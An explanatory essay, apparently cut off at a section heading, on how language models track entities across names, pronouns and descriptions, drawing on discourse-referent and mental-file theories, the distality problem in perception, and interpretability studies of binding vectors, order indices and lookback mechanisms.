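# Entity tracking across names, pronouns and changing descriptions in language models

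## What stays the same when the words for an individual change?

Entity tracking means distinguishing the people and things mentioned in a text and matching each with the information given about it. Human readers mostly do this without noticing. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and they often give answers that seem to require entity tracking too. It is harder to establish what happens inside them, because a right answer can come from a representation of the individual or from something much simpler, such as a preference for the last person named.

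A four-sentence story shows what the work involves:

> Mara Quill was a nurse. Her patients called her Wren. She left the hospital and opened a bakery. The baker hired Tom.

The baker's first job, or at least the earliest one in the story, was nursing, but no single sentence states this. A reader has to take "the baker" to be whoever opened the bakery, "she" to be the woman whom the patients called Wren, and "her" to be Mara Quill, whose job is given in the opening sentence. The first step is a guess, since the story never calls Mara a baker, but it is a safe one because people who open bakeries usually bake and nobody else in the story is a candidate.

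A referring expression is a name, pronoun or description that picks out an individual, such as "Mara Quill", "she" or "the baker". Coreference is the relation between two expressions that pick out the same individual. An alias, such as "Wren", is an additional name for an individual.

The question about the baker draws on three separable abilities. Identity tracking is recognizing which individual each mention refers to, even when mentions of one individual are worded differently or mentions of different individuals are similar. Binding ties an individual to the attributes the text states, so that a reader who has identified Mara can retrieve "nurse". State tracking updates an individual's current properties as events change them. A reader with good binding but no state tracking would get the baker's first job right but would say that Mara is still a nurse. A system could also produce "nurse"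 with none of these abilities, because it is the only job the story mentions besides "baker". That shortcut would stop working if the story also said that Tom used to be a plumber.

Rewording a sentence is different from redescribing a person. "Mara Quill worked as a nurse" paraphrases the story's opening. "The baker hired Tom" and "the woman whose patients called her Wren hired Tom" are not paraphrases of each other, because either could be true while the other was false, for example if Mara had sold the bakery the week before. Both are about Mara, but only someone who has followed the story knows that. A representation is paraphrase invariant if it stays the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A model's representations could be paraphrase invariant for every sentence of the story and still have nothing that links the baker to the nurse. The same description can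 also come to refer to someone else, as "the baker" would if Mara sold the bakery to Tom.

### Files

Linguists and philosophers both picture a reader keeping a file on each individual. The reader can add or remove information, but keeps using the same file when the words for the individual change.

In *Discourse Referents*, a 1969 paper that became a book chapter in 1976, the linguist Lauri Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text to answer questions about it. The machine has to keep a record for every individual and add whatever it learns from the text about that individual. Names seemed easy, because a new name means a new person and a new record, while a familiar name matches an existing record. Descriptions are harder, because no simple look-up connects "the man Bill saw yesterday" with the right record. But "Wren" is an exception to the rule for names. It is a new name, so it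 should open a new record, and only the words "called her" show that it belongs to someone who already has one.

Karttunen's main concern was when indefinite phrases such as "a car" give the machine a new individual to record. The test is whether later text can refer back to that individual. "It is black" makes sense after "Bill has a car" but not after "Bill doesn't have a car". An indefinite phrase that allows a later pronoun or definite description establishes a discourse referent, which is an individual that a text introduces for later reference, whether or not it exists in the world. After "Bill saw a unicorn", for example, a speaker can add that the unicorn had a gold mane. (Karttunen (1968) had already used the term in *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?*)

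Whether a phrase like "an apartment" introduces something that later sentences can refer to depends on the words around it. "John managed to find an apartment" introduces an apartment, but "John forgot to write a term paper" introduces no term paper. "John didn't fail to find an answer" does introduce an answer, because the two negatives cancel out. In an abstract of the same paper, Karttunen gives the example "Mary wants to marry a Swede", which can be followed by "He is tall" only if Mary has a particular Swede in mind. A machine that opened a new record for every noun would get many such cases wrong. It would make a mistake in the first sentence of Mara's story, where "a nurse" describes Mara and doesn't introduce a second person.

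In the early 1980s Irene Heim turned the picture into a theory of meaning, file change semantics, on which a sentence's meaning is the change that it makes to a file of cards. Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, traces the metaphor to a tool of historical research, a set of cards with one topic on each and cross-references between them. Heim's basic instruction, which Fraurud (1990), in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*, quotes, is to start a new card for an indefinite and to update a suitable old card for a definite. Adding Karttunen's treatment of names, the story goes roughly like this:

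| Sentence | Mara's card | Other cards |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Quill was a nurse. | New card: nurse | None |
| Her patients called her Wren. | Add the alias "Wren" | New card for the patients |
| She left the hospital and opened a bakery. | Move "nurse" to the past; add "opened a bakery" | New cards for the hospital and the bakery |
| The baker hired Tom. | Add "hired Tom" | New card for Tom, with a cross-reference to Mara's |

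"The hospital" breaks the instruction because it is definite but has no old card. Heim handles such cases by accommodation, which means adding enough to the file for the phrase to make sense. Fraurud doubts that they are exceptions in need of repair. In eleven Swedish non-fiction texts, totaling a little over 10,000 words, only 36% of the phrases built on a definite noun referred to something already mentioned. About 61% were first mentions. The indefinites didn't fit the textbook pattern either, since three quarters of them introduced something that was never mentioned again. So the word "the" is a poor guide to whether a reader already has a card for something, and most of the cards a reader could start would never get a second entry.

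Webber, in *Structure and Ostension in the Interpretation of Discourse Deixis*, treats Karttunen's discourse referents, Heim's file cards and Kamp's reference markers as names for the entities in a discourse model, which a listener builds while following a text. These entities have the properties that the text ascribes to them and need not correspond to anything real.

Philosophers proposed files for another purpose, to explain how a thought can be about one particular thing. *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* uses the example of a wombat called Patrick. A person can think about Patrick himself or about the world's oldest wombat. If Patrick is the oldest, both thoughts are about him. If another wombat turns out to be older, the second thought is about that wombat, but the first is still about Patrick. According to the theory, thoughts of the first kind use a mental file, and the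 entries in the file don't determine which individual it is about. A file can be about Patrick even if it describes him as a groundhog named Patricia, provided that its information came from him. The theory also explains how someone can rationally believe that Patrick is cute and Fat Pat is not. If they haven't realised that Patrick is Fat Pat, they have two files for one wombat. A reader who skipped the second sentence of Mara's story would be in the same position with "Mara" and "Wren".

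Mara's file has to remain hers when its entries change, as when "nurse" moves into the past and "opened a bakery" is added. Linguists and philosophers disagree about how one finds the right file. Mental files theorists deny that the entries are used to find it, whereas for Zeevat a card fits "the baker" only if it contains that description. Zeevat's version seems closer to how people read texts, since a newcomer to Mara's story has only the words to go by. A discourse referent may also be something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn, whereas mental files refer to real things through causal or historical connections. A state with such a connection might have distal content, which is content about a thing in the world rather than about the nearer signals (here, words) that carry information about it.

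*The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* is sceptical of the theory's most ambitious version, which holds that mental files are a single psychological kind that underlies all singular thought and nothing else. The psychological data do not support that version, although vision seems to use "object files" to track moving things. It is safer to define a file by its function, which something in a reader or a model may perform, and to leave open what that something is made of.

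### What a transformer has to work with

Ji, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models*, designed a model to keep a separate vector for each entity. The model updated that vector with new information at every mention, and it learned from texts in which people had marked which mentions referred to the same entity. Today's language models have no such component, so if they keep a separate record of each entity, they must have learned to do so through training on text.

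Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector, which becomes a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the last position to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

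Some of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head working at "she" can weight every token so far, with most of the weight on "Mara", and copy part of the information there to "she". The rest comes from feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.

Attention looks only backwards, so later text cannot change the vectors at "Mara Quill". They are the same whether Mara goes on to open a bakery or rob a bank. A transformer therefore cannot keep a file on Mara where her name first appears and update it as the story proceeds, in the way the table above suggests. It could write a new version of the file at each later mention, so that the vector at "baker" would hold the most recent one. Or it could leave each fact near the words that stated it and gather the facts when a question requires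 them. Either arrangement could give the right answer about the baker's first job, and a model might well use a mixture.

### Reading a vector and changing it

Researchers have to look inside the model to tell such arrangements apart. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) distinguishes behavioral probing, which works from the model's output, from diagnostic probing. In Toshniwal's chess experiments, the model reads a game written as text and has to continue a move. If it sends a piece to a square that the rules forbid, it has probably lost track of the board. A legal move is some evidence that it has kept track, but does not show where in the model the pieces' positions are represented, or whether the model represents the whole board.

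Diagnostic probing examines the vectors directly, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs). Researchers could collect the vector at "baker" from thousands of stories like Mara's, label each with the baker's earlier job, and train a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each job and picks the job with the highest sum. If the classifier does well on new stories, the vector at "baker" carries information about the earlier job. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might work out the answer from partial information in the vector, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model.

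A probe may read information that the model never uses. Suppose one number in the vector at "baker" is 1 if Mara was a nurse and 0 if she was not, and every later layer multiplies this number by zero. The probe will detect whether Mara was a nurse without error, but changing the number from 1 to 0 would not change what the model writes.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations by replacing activations in one run with those from another and observing the effect on the output. For example, suppose that in one story Mara was a nurse, Tom was a plumber, and Mara opened the bakery. In a second story, Mara was a teacher, Tom was a pilot, and Tom opened the bakery. Both stories end by asking for the baker's first job. A researcher can run the model on the first story but, at some layer, replace the vector at "baker" with the one from the second.

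If the answer remains "nurse", replacing the vector at that layer made no difference, perhaps because the model also had the information elsewhere. If the answer becomes "pilot", the vector carried the job itself. The answer "plumber" would be the most interesting, since Tom is a plumber only in the story the model is now reading. The vector must then have carried something that the later layers used to find Tom and retrieve his job from that story. A linear probe could hardly have shown this, because it doesn't test how the rest of the model uses a vector. Even the answer "plumber" wouldn't show whether the vector represented the man, the word "Tom", or merely the second person in the story.

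## When is an inner state about an object and not about the words that signal it?

A vector that a model uses to retrieve Tom's job might represent Tom, the name "Tom" or whichever person comes second in the story. Philosophers of perception face a similar problem. When somebody sees a snake, light from the snake forms a snake-shaped image on the retina, which triggers signals in the optic nerve that produce a state in the brain. The snake and the image both cause that state, so why is it about the snake and not the image?

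When someone sees a snake, the snake is a distal cause of their inner state, far back in the causal chain, and the retinal image is a proximal cause, close to the brain. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about the snake and not the retinal image. Few people doubt that perception is about distal things. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make little sense if their state represented a pattern of firing in the retina.

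Causes alone don't explain what an inner state is about. According to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a mental state is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause the state that means "cow", but so do cow-shaped images on the retina, so the theory doesn't single out cows as what the state is about. Nobody accepts the theory in that form, but Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the same problem arises in more refined theories.

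Many theories of what an inner state is about appeal to biological functions. The function of a mechanism is, roughly, whatever earlier versions of it did that led natural selection to preserve it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. On these theories, a perceptual state is about whatever the mechanism behind it has the function of responding to, and the state misrepresents if it occurs without that thing. The usual example is a toad. The T5(2) cells in its midbrain fire when a worm crawls past, and this response helped the toad's ancestors to eat. But a toad can only detect worms by detecting worm-shaped images, so natural selection favored the response to the images as well. The mechanism therefore has both functions, and the firing has two contents, the worm and the worm-shaped image.

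(Philosophers also argue about whether the toad represents the worm as a worm, as food, or as something small and elongated that moves lengthwise. They call this the vertical problem. It takes for granted that the state is about the thing in front of the toad.)

The philosopher Karen Neander proposed a way to decide whether the toad's firing is about images or worms. The toad responds to images as a means of responding to worms, and not the other way round, so the firing is about worms. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, objected that this rule can select too distant a cause. If insects turned red when they ate potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium, the toads would respond to red as a means of responding to potassium. Neander's rule would then have the toads see potassium. She could not easily accept that result because she thought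 that perception represents visible surface properties.

### When every signal is a word

A model trained only on text never receives anything like a retinal image of an object. Suppose that Mount Etna erupts, a reporter watches and writes an article, and a language model processes it. The eruption causes the reporter's experience, which leads to the words, which produce the model's vectors. One could say that a given vector is about the eruption or about the sentence reporting it. If the reporter had made the whole thing up, the article could have been identical, and then every vector would have been identical too.

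Vision has a similar problem, since a good rubber snake produces the same image as a real one. A person can touch the snake to check, but a model that has only text can check a report only against other reports and what it learned from its training text.

A linear probe cannot settle whether an inner state is about an object or about the words that signal it. If eruptions and the sentences that report them occur together in the test data, a probe that separates articles about eruptions from other articles detects both equally well. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories relying on information alone assign content to the wrong point in the causal chain between an object and an inner state. The same worry applies to inferring a state's content from a probe's success.

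Functions are harder to apply to language models than constancy, which one can at least test for by varying a model's inputs and checking what stays the same. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) stresses that language models arose without anything resembling the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes behind biological representation. Training does select some internal mechanisms over others, but that doesn't settle whether it gives them functions of the right kind.

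### Schulte's answer

A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards a player, although its image on the retina grows rapidly. White paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. A constancy mechanism produces the same kind of state in response to the same object or property, even as the incoming signals vary. According to Schulte, a perceptual state has distal content only if such a mechanism produces it.

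Toads have size constancy. An object 1 cm high casts an image 2° high on the toad's retina when it is far away and 32° high when it is very close, and the T5(2) cells respond in both cases. Schulte argues from this that no single type of retinal pattern normally causes the cells to fire. The only cause present on every normal occasion is the object itself, with its real size. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of responding to objects of that kind, not to any particular image.

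This leaves a loophole, because an image that is 2° high, or 3°, or 4°, and so on up to 32°, is also present every time. Schulte closes it with a naturalness condition, under which a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, which he takes to mean the least disjunctive one. The state then represents a small object rather than a long list of images joined by "or".

Schulte adds an immediacy condition for the potassium case, because "red speck" and "potassium-rich snack" are about equally natural. The condition selects the nearest of the remaining causes, so the toad represents a red speck.

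What happened while the mechanism was acquiring its function also matters. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points out that a capacity for constancy doesn't help if it was never exercised. If the toad's ancestors had met worms at only one distance and in one light, the same type of image would have accompanied every worm, and there would be as much reason to say the cells represent that image as to say they represent the worm. Something similar should hold for text. If every sentence about a person in the training data used the same name, the person's presence each time would not be a reason to say the model represents the person rather than the name.

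### Garson's objections and Dretske's alternative

Garson raised three objections in 2019, and argued that an older proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske does better.

Dretske (1986) considers an animal that can detect a snake by sight or by sound, where either signal is enough to produce the same inner state. The state is no more about the sight than about the sound, so it is about neither, which leaves the snake. The same argument applies to any mechanism that turns several different signals into one state. A constancy mechanism is one example, though apparently a narrow one, because all the standard cases stay within a single sense.

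Garson objects that Schulte's argument for requiring constancy is really Dretske's argument for the more general requirement. This is like arguing that knowledge requires *justified* true belief but giving only reasons to think it requires true belief. Schulte might reply that he was only trying to explain sensory perception. Garson answers that, other things being equal, a theory is better if it also covers states that receive input from several senses.

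The naturalness condition seems ad hoc to Garson because, although it gives the right result, it does not follow from anything deeper about content. Dretske used learning to rule out the long list of signals as the state's content. A kangaroo rat, for example, may detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound and be able to learn to detect them by smell. Only a limited number of signals trigger its snake state at any moment, but it can always learn another, so no finite list remains correct over time. Garson adds that the function of the rat's mechanism is to respond to whatever signals learning recruits, rather than to a particular list.

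Garson thinks the immediacy condition is plausible but solves a different problem. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. Whether it represents the insect as red or as full of potassium is a case of the vertical problem.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms fail and that Dretske's alternative isn't viable. He raises an empirical problem for it and another about response functions that change. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Schulte wrote with Neander, adds that if misrepresentation requires this kind of learning, innate perceptual systems apparently cannot misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe. Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement two years later. According to the entry, it is still disputed whether learning would solve the distality problem even for animals that can learn.

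For language models, the disagreement matters less than the common ground. Garson accepts the general form of Schulte's solution, in which many different signals lead to one state. Dretske's emphasis on learning is still suggestive, because a sentence such as "Her patients called her Wren" gives a reader a new sign for someone already introduced, and a text can add any number of such signs.

### Is constancy enough?

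Schulte uses constancy as one part of a theory that also needs functions, naturalness and immediacy. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued for the much stronger claim that perceptual constancies are necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation.

Burge starts from the fact that the same sensory signal can have different causes. As someone walks around a square table, its retinal image keeps changing, and tables of other shapes could have produced each of those images. The visual system still produces a perception of one unchanging square table, through automatic processes that favor likely causes over unlikely ones. In Burge's view, this separates how the table is from how it affects the viewer. A state that makes this separation can be accurate or inaccurate about the table, and so it represents the table. It is inaccurate when the actual cause is unusual.

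Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy isn't sufficient for representation. They compare it with shivering, which has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can misfire too, but Burge would count it as a mere response, not a representation. The main difference is that a constancy mechanism indicates something farther away. Burge thinks this matters because telling a distal cause from a proximal one amounts to telling reality from appearance. But a retinal image is as real as a table. Variation in the signals doesn't seem to matter either. A sphere's image keeps the same shape from every angle, and it would be odd if people could represent cubes but not spheres.

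Adams and Maher also object that a system represents in its own right only if it can adjust when it gets things wrong. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window cannot do anything about it, whereas a person who decides to keep quiet can notice a lapse and stop talking. Constancy mechanisms misjudge sizes in predictable ways (under-constancy) and cannot correct themselves, though they may belong to a larger system that can. Some evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls, which would give the monkeys their own standard of accuracy.

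This is a serious problem for Burge but a smaller one for Schulte, who does not rely on constancy alone to explain representation. It does mean that finding a constancy in a language model would not by itself show that the model represents anything.

Balthazar's main objection applies directly to Schulte and is the most useful one for thinking about text. It starts from how a visual system could achieve constancy. In the example, a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it sits beside a gray one that reflects half. A simple visual system treats whichever region sends back the most light as white and judges the other by comparison.

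| Light falling on the surfaces | Light from the white surface | Light from the gray surface | Which one looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | The white one |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | The white one |
| 3 on the white one, 9 on the gray one | 3 | 4.5 | The gray one |

The first two rows show constancy. The amount of light from the white surface halves, but the surface still looks white. In both rows, the white surface is also the brightest region and sends back twice as much light as its neighbor. The illusion in the last row shows that the visual system responds to this relation in the light. A proximal cause is therefore present on every normal occasion, so Schulte's argument no longer singles out the surface.

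Appealing to naturalness again may not help, because Balthazar doubts that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest region in view. The relation between the regions isn't a list joined by "or", and some relations, such as distance, are as natural as properties get. The color of a surface depends on relations too. In many materials, an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's current energy level and a higher one. So varying the signals isn't enough to show that a state is about the object. One also has to ask whether the signals have something in common that the state could be about instead.

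### Paraphrase invariance as a constancy for text

In vision the object stays the same while its images vary. In text the meaning of a sentence can stay the same while its wording varies, which makes paraphrase invariance an obvious counterpart to perceptual constancy. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) turns the definition into a formula. Take a model's vectors for all the tokens of a text x at one layer and pool them, for instance by averaging, into a single vector Φ(x). For a paraphrase T(x), invariance requires that

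Φ(T(x)) ≈ Φ(x)

A model that assigned the same vector to every text would pass this test perfectly. The definition is therefore informative only if paraphrases must also cluster together and remain distinguishable from texts with different meanings, as the paper's hypothesis requires.

An experiment in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much rewording matters. It used 750 generated sentences and compared pairs of models by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which finds which sentences have similar vectors within each model, then measures how well the two models' patterns agree. One model always read the original sentences, while the other read either the originals or one of three altered versions.

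| What the other model read | Agreement (RSA) |
|---|---|
| The original sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The original words in scrambled order | 0.22 |
| Word lists | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing lowered agreement by about 6% of its original value, while scrambling lowered it by more than half, even though it kept every word. Two other measures of agreement ranked the conditions in the same order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases did. In later layers, paraphrases moved closer to the originals and matched them better than scrambled sentences did. Early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present.

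These numbers measure agreement between models, not how far a sentence's vector moves within one model when someone rewords the sentence. They still bear on invariance, because agreement could hardly have held up so well if rewording had rearranged the second model's vectors. The scrambled condition is a limited control, because scrambling ruins the grammar along with the meaning. A harder test would compare "the nurse hired the baker" with "the baker hired the nurse", which have the same words and are both grammatical but differ in meaning.

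Rewording a question gives a similar result. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) studied how a model's representations of a text change when the prompt asks "What emotion does this text express?" It estimated that change from three rewordings of the question and tested the estimates on new texts against the representations under the original wording. In the language model Llama3-8B-Instruct, the estimates from the rewordings did almost as well as the one from the original question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which also takes images, a similar test about artistic style succeeded mainly in the deeper layers.

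Finer-grained measurements look less stable. A sparse autoencoder breaks a vector down into many features, and the TopK type keeps only a fixed number of the strongest. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of features that weaken when the wording changes. One feature ranked 128th for a text about the favorite color of Tyka Nelson's brother, but fell to 205th when the paraphrase used "most cherished color" instead. Another, for a text about ad blockers, fell from 128th to 134th. With a cutoff at 128, both would switch off. These are selected examples of features right at the cutoff, where a small drop in strength is enough, so they may reveal more about the autoencoder than about the model. They are a reason to be cautious about any claim that "the same feature" survives a paraphrase.

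### What surviving a paraphrase rules out

Suppose a vector in a model is nearly the same for "Mara Quill was a nurse", "Mara Quill worked as a nurse" and "Mara Quill had a job as a nurse", but different for sentences with other meanings. The vector is then not about any one of these strings. Schulte's reasoning about the toad applies here, because no single string is present in every case.

The vector might instead be about what the sentences mean, or about a class of strings. This class need not be an arbitrary list. Sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar continuations, and grouping them by their continuations would help a model learn to predict text. Having similar continuations is a property of the text, like the relation between bright regions in Balthazar's example, and the naturalness condition would not clearly exclude it. Or the vector might simply depend on the words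 "Mara Quill" and "nurse", which all three sentences contain.

Mara herself is farther away than any of these. If she were a real person, she would be one of the causes of the sentences about her, but the text's statement that she was a nurse would be a nearer cause and seems about as natural. The immediacy condition would then favor the text's statement. Paraphrases can't separate the two, because they keep both the person and the meaning fixed. Separating them requires changing what the text says about Mara while keeping her the same person, for example by describing her first as "the nurse" and later as "the baker".

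## How does a language model tie an individual to the facts stated about it?

To recognize the baker as the former nurse, a model must first have tied "nurse" to Mara and not to Tom. Facts about famous people can come from a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. Mara exists only in her story, so whatever ties her to nursing has to be in the model's activations. Psychologists study a similar problem in vision, where someone who sees a green square and a blue circle has to keep track of which color belongs to which shape.

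### Binding vectors

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an answer that later work has mostly refined. In its main test, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then has to name Bob's city.

They suggested that the model marks both members of a pair with matching labels. "Alice" and "France" carry one label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. The labels are vectors, and the model attaches them by simple addition. For the pair in place k:

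activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The content vectors, f and g, depend only on the word. The binding vectors, b and c, depend only on which pair the word belongs to. For a given pair, b(k) and c(k) need not be the same vector, as long as later processing can match them. (Each "activation" here is really a stack of vectors, one for every layer at that word.)

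If this is right, researchers should be able to change the content without changing the binding. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA-30B. Suppose a different story begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. Replacing the activations at "France" with those from "Italy" should make the model place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok, because "Italy" was also in the first pair of its story. The model's answers followed this pattern. When the researchers replaced the name as well, the model could answer questions about the new person but gave no clear answer about the old one.

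Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that language models do not simply match each name with the nearest country. The models they studied apply information about position separately in every layer, so the researchers could swap the apparent positions of "France" and "Thailand" without altering either vector. A model that relied on position would then have placed Alice in Bangkok. The answers hardly changed, apart from a general drift towards whichever country appeared to come later.

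In the most direct test, the researchers changed the labels themselves. The difference between b(0) and b(1) is easy to estimate, although neither can be read off a single activation. The researchers averaged the activations at second names over 500 stories and subtracted the average at first names. Because the people differ from story to story, this mostly cancels the information about who they are and leaves the difference in labels. They did the same for the countries. Adding the difference to the activation at the first name or country and subtracting it from the activation at the second should swap the two labels.

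| Change to the activations | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Scores near zero mean that the model reliably gave each person the other one's city, since a confused model would have been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, as it should if the labels work by matching.

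The labels also worked outside the stories they came from. In stories about three people and their capitals, the model scored 88% with labels estimated from stories of the same kind. It scored 80% with labels from sentences about people's favorite foods and 71% with labels from sentences about colored shapes. Guessing would have given 33%. The model scored 87% with labels from sentences that listed all the names before all the countries and matched them with "respectively", so the labels can't simply mark words that share a clause.

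Swapping labels generally worked better in larger models, except in a multiple-choice task where the model had to remember which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Separate labels are a common way to bind things but not the only one, and in this task tulu-13b seemed to store the letter directly with the option. Copying the activations from the end of "Negative" in one prompt to the end of "Negative" in another was almost enough to change which letter went with that option, although the words at those positions were identical.

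Bob's binding vector marks the second pair in the story and contains nothing specific to Bob. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from hundreds of stories in which the second person was somebody else, and it still worked for him. They also found that mixtures of binding vectors could serve as new labels, provided that the labels in one story were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. This suggests that the labels lie along some continuous scale.

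### The order index

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a likely candidate for the scale. They gave Llama2-7B stories in which seven objects are in seven boxes, each labeled with a letter, and then asked what one box contained. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the story introduced them, regardless of their letters or contents. A position along this direction is an order index, a signal that marks something by its place in that order.

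The researchers then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction, in a story where Box Z came first and held coffee. The boxes after it held, in order, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat.

| Steps along the direction | Model's answer for Box Z |
|---|---|
| 0 | coffee |
| 1 | stone |
| 2 | map |
| 3 | map |
| 4 | string |
| 5 | watch |
| 6 | meat |

The answers move down the list, though "map" appears twice and "coat" is missing. Dai and colleagues explain that each position in the order covers a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one stretch or skip the next. They found the same kind of direction in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

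An item's order index can stay the same when its position in the text changes. For example, adding "I will find out that" to the start of the story moves every later word but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. When Dai and colleagues added openings of different lengths, the value along the direction followed the order of the boxes and had almost no correlation with the length of the opening. This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's test of position, because each activation could already have contained its order index by the time they moved it.

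In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues rewrote the stories so that the objects had nothing to do with the boxes. A story might mention an apple, place Box E "somewhere else", and describe the bell and Box F as "scattered around". The apple's index still matched Box E's almost as well as when the apple was inside it. A matching index therefore can't represent the apple as being in the box. Either some other part of the model must represent that relation, or the model must treat things with the same index as going together by default.

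In stories where several objects shared a box, the objects' positions along the direction tended to be closer to their own box's position than to those of other boxes, so the index isn't just a count of nouns. But it still marks a place in a list, so Mara would have a different order index in a story that introduced her first than in one that introduced her after Tom.

Dai and colleagues used only artificial sentences and examined only the vectors in the question. They did not identify the components that produce or use the index.

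### How the index finds the answer

Some of those components were already known. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) had traced the attention heads that Llama-7B uses for the same kind of task, with seven boxes whose contents never change. They found 72 heads that were enough for the task. With every other head's output fixed at its average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the whole model, compared with 14% for guessing.

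The heads form four groups, which pass information from one to the next:

1. Structure readers work at the earlier mention of the box and gather information from the clause around it.
2. Position detectors work at the box's letter in the question and pick up where in the list the box was.
3. Position transmitters carry this information to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy its name into the answer.

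The evidence for the two middle groups comes from activation patching. In one story a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In another, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the question is about Box C. Patching replaces the output of the position heads in the first story with their output from the second. If these heads carried the object, the answer would become "computer". If they carried the letter C, it would match no box in the first story. In most cases the model answered "cross", the third object in the first story.

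(The researchers' main interest was in what further training does. Two versions of the model with extra training in arithmetic got 82% of the box questions right. They mostly used the same heads, and putting the output of their value fetchers into the original model raised it to their level. Practice at arithmetic had apparently improved the old mechanism without replacing it.)

A year later, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) described the whole process in Llama-3-70B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model must answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The model processes the word "coffee" before it reaches the question, but it can already compute information that would help it answer a question about the coffee.

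The researchers call this arrangement a lookback. The model copies a piece of information, such as an order index, to two later positions. One copy goes to a word that the model may have to look up again, where it acts as an address for the payload, the information to be retrieved, which is stored beside it. The other copy goes to the position where the model will use the payload, and acts as a pointer. An attention head there compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier words, gives most weight to the one that matches, and retrieves its payload.

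The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about a drink. In the first, the pointer consists of the order indices of the character and container in the question. It matches an address at a drink, where the payload is only the drink's order index. The model then uses that index as the pointer for the second lookback, which retrieves the drink's name.

The researchers tested a prediction of this account with two stories. In the first, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The second story has new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, and its right answer is "tea", the first drink. They took the vector at the last token of the second story and put it into the first story, one layer at a time.

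| Where they replaced the vector | Answer in the first story | What the vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 34 to 52 | beer | The order index of the first drink |
| After layer 56 | tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, so the model could only reach it by taking "the first drink" from one story and looking up the first drink in the other. This real result shows what the answer "plumber" would show in the imagined patch on Mara's story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

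Similar experiments located the earlier steps. The indices of characters and containers are at the words for those characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and then at the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38. When a story adds that one character can see what the other is doing, a third lookback brings in information about the character being watched. Prakash and colleagues think this information is also an order index, although stories with two characters can't be used to confirm this or rule it out.

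So for much of the computation, the model represents the drink at the last token as "the first drink" and not yet as "beer". It also seems to represent the characters as the first and second person mentioned. With only two characters and two drinks, the model needs only an order index to tell them apart.

### Three mechanisms at once

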